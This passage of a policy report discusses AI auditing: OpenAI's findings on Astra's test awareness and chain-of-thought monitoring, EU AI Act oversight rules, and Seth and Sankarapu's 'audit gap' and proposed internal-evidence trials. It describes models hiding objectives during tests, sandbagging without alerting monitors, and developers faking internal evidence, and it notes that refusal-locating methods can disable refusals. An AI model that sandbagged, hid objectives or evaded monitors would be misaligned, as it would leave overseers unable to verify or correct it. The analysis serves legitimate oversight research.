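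In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged awareness of tests by the models' chains of thought, which showed it in 9.6% of these tasks for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that most of Mythos Preview's awareness of tests was unspoken. If the same is true of Astra, 9.6% is an underestimate.

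The chain of thought is also becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra includes less incriminating information in it than earlier models did and has more control over what it writes there. When told to underperform on a test, Astra could do so without alerting the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in text about something else, but the model can now do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI says these results make it important to develop audits that do not depend on the chain of thought, and it is investigating methods based on activations.

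### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

European law also sets general requirements for companies to help people understand AI systems. Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and any functions that help explain its output.

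Article 14 of the Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

Neither article requires a glassbox model or a particular kind of explanation. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) objects that Article 14 sets no minimum fidelity for the tools that help people interpret a system, so a heat map might be enough to comply. In the X-ray experiments, heat maps highlighted a hospital's tag even for models that ignored it.

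A warning about automation bias may not be enough either, because people over-relied on AI suggestions even when a program made them decide for themselves first. A provider could check its design by testing whether overseers catch the system's mistakes, but neither article requires this.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law covers.

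### What outside evaluators may inspect

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including large language models. Article 55 requires providers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to test them and to assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their market access and fine providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

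Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model through an API or by further technical means, including source code. The article does not mention the model's activations, though its wording may be broad enough to cover them. Source code without the model's weights would reveal little about what the model has learned.

In the United States, outside audits depend mainly on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

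Several organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, already test leading models under voluntary agreements. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the evidence these organisations publish is overwhelmingly about the models' behaviour, although the UK institute has deeper access to some models.

The access can also be brief. OpenAI reports that Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage, and for two of those days had fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

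### The argument that behaviour is not enough

In a May 2026 paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that rules increasingly assume there is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, while developers and evaluators mostly supply behavioural tests. A model that hides an objective during a test can give the same answers as one with no hidden objective. Barez and colleagues likewise write that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive models.

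Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and models without one always pass a certain test. If models with a hidden objective pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 2% (0.02 / 0.92). If they always pass because they recognise the test, the chance stays at 10%, however many tests of the same kind the model passes.

Behavioural tests are therefore useless only against a model that hides perfectly. They worked well on Anthropic's three saboteur models, which did not try to hide. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a certain ability.

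They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access that a rule's evidence presumes and the access that independent evaluators usually have. They measure both on a scale with five levels:

| Level of access | What the evaluator can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's outputs |
| Outside-the-box | Documents about the model and its training as well |
| Grey-box | Activations or other internal data, usually under contract |
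| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever the state's legal powers allow |

They applied this scale to 21 laws, guidelines and company policies and concluded that every one of them assumes something that outsiders could not verify. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to being fully verifiable, because it mostly covers properties that behavioural tests can measure.

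Seth and Sankarapu's ratings are less reliable than their argument. They code both Article 55 and California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, as relying on behavioural tests and documents, yet they rate the gap as closable for Article 55 and beyond the tools in current use for SB-53. Since the access is the same, the difference must come from their judgement of the safety claims. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts. Article 14 was not one of the four, and they wrongly describe it as requiring overseers to interpret the output correctly. The Act requires the provider to make correct interpretation possible.

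They also argue that some developers are moving in the wrong direction. Google DeepMind has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more limited, practical methods, while Anthropic has continued its ambitious programme. These are research choices, and they don't show what Google DeepMind examines before a release.

### Would access to the internals close the gap?

Some researchers think that auditors could already use internal evidence if developers gave them structured access, meaning controlled access under contract and in a secure computing environment. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supports it with three kinds of evidence:

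- A linear probe on the activations must recognise the relevant requests with an AUC of at least 0.95.
- Switching off the components thought to cause the refusals must make refusals much less common, by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison with the model before safety training must show that this training produced the mechanism.

An outside evaluator would repeat all three analyses in a sealed environment that keeps the weights secret. The amount of computing would be fixed in advance, for instance at one day on a single leading AI chip. The evaluator would publish the result whether or not the evidence held up.

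This design answers some of the practical objections, but only for smaller models. Seth and Sankarapu consider it feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than 405 billion, current secure environments would add prohibitive costs. The third comparison also requires the model as it was before safety training, which companies may not want to share with outsiders for competitive reasons. Detailed results could also help attackers, because a method that locates the source of a model's refusals can be used to disable it.

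The methods' immaturity is harder to overcome. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But in the sandbagging game, harmless habits set off the auditors' probe. Seth and Sankarapu also cite Anthropic's auditing game and its audit of the saboteurs, but neither shows that access to activations helped. A developer could also train a model to produce tidy internal evidence that has little to do with how it behaves in use. Seth and Sankarapu hope that requiring three kinds of evidence will make this harder.

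The trial would also test the wrong kind of claim. It accepts only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of test cases, such as refusals, which evaluators can already check by asking the model for dangerous help. But the paper's central complaint is that nobody can verify from behaviour that a model has no hidden objective. Even with full access, an auditor who finds no feature for a hidden objective may have missed it.

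Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives without internal evidence, or if trials showed that internal evidence worked no better than good behavioural tests. If the trials cannot produce repeatable results, they want regulators to ask developers for narrower safety claims that somebody can check.
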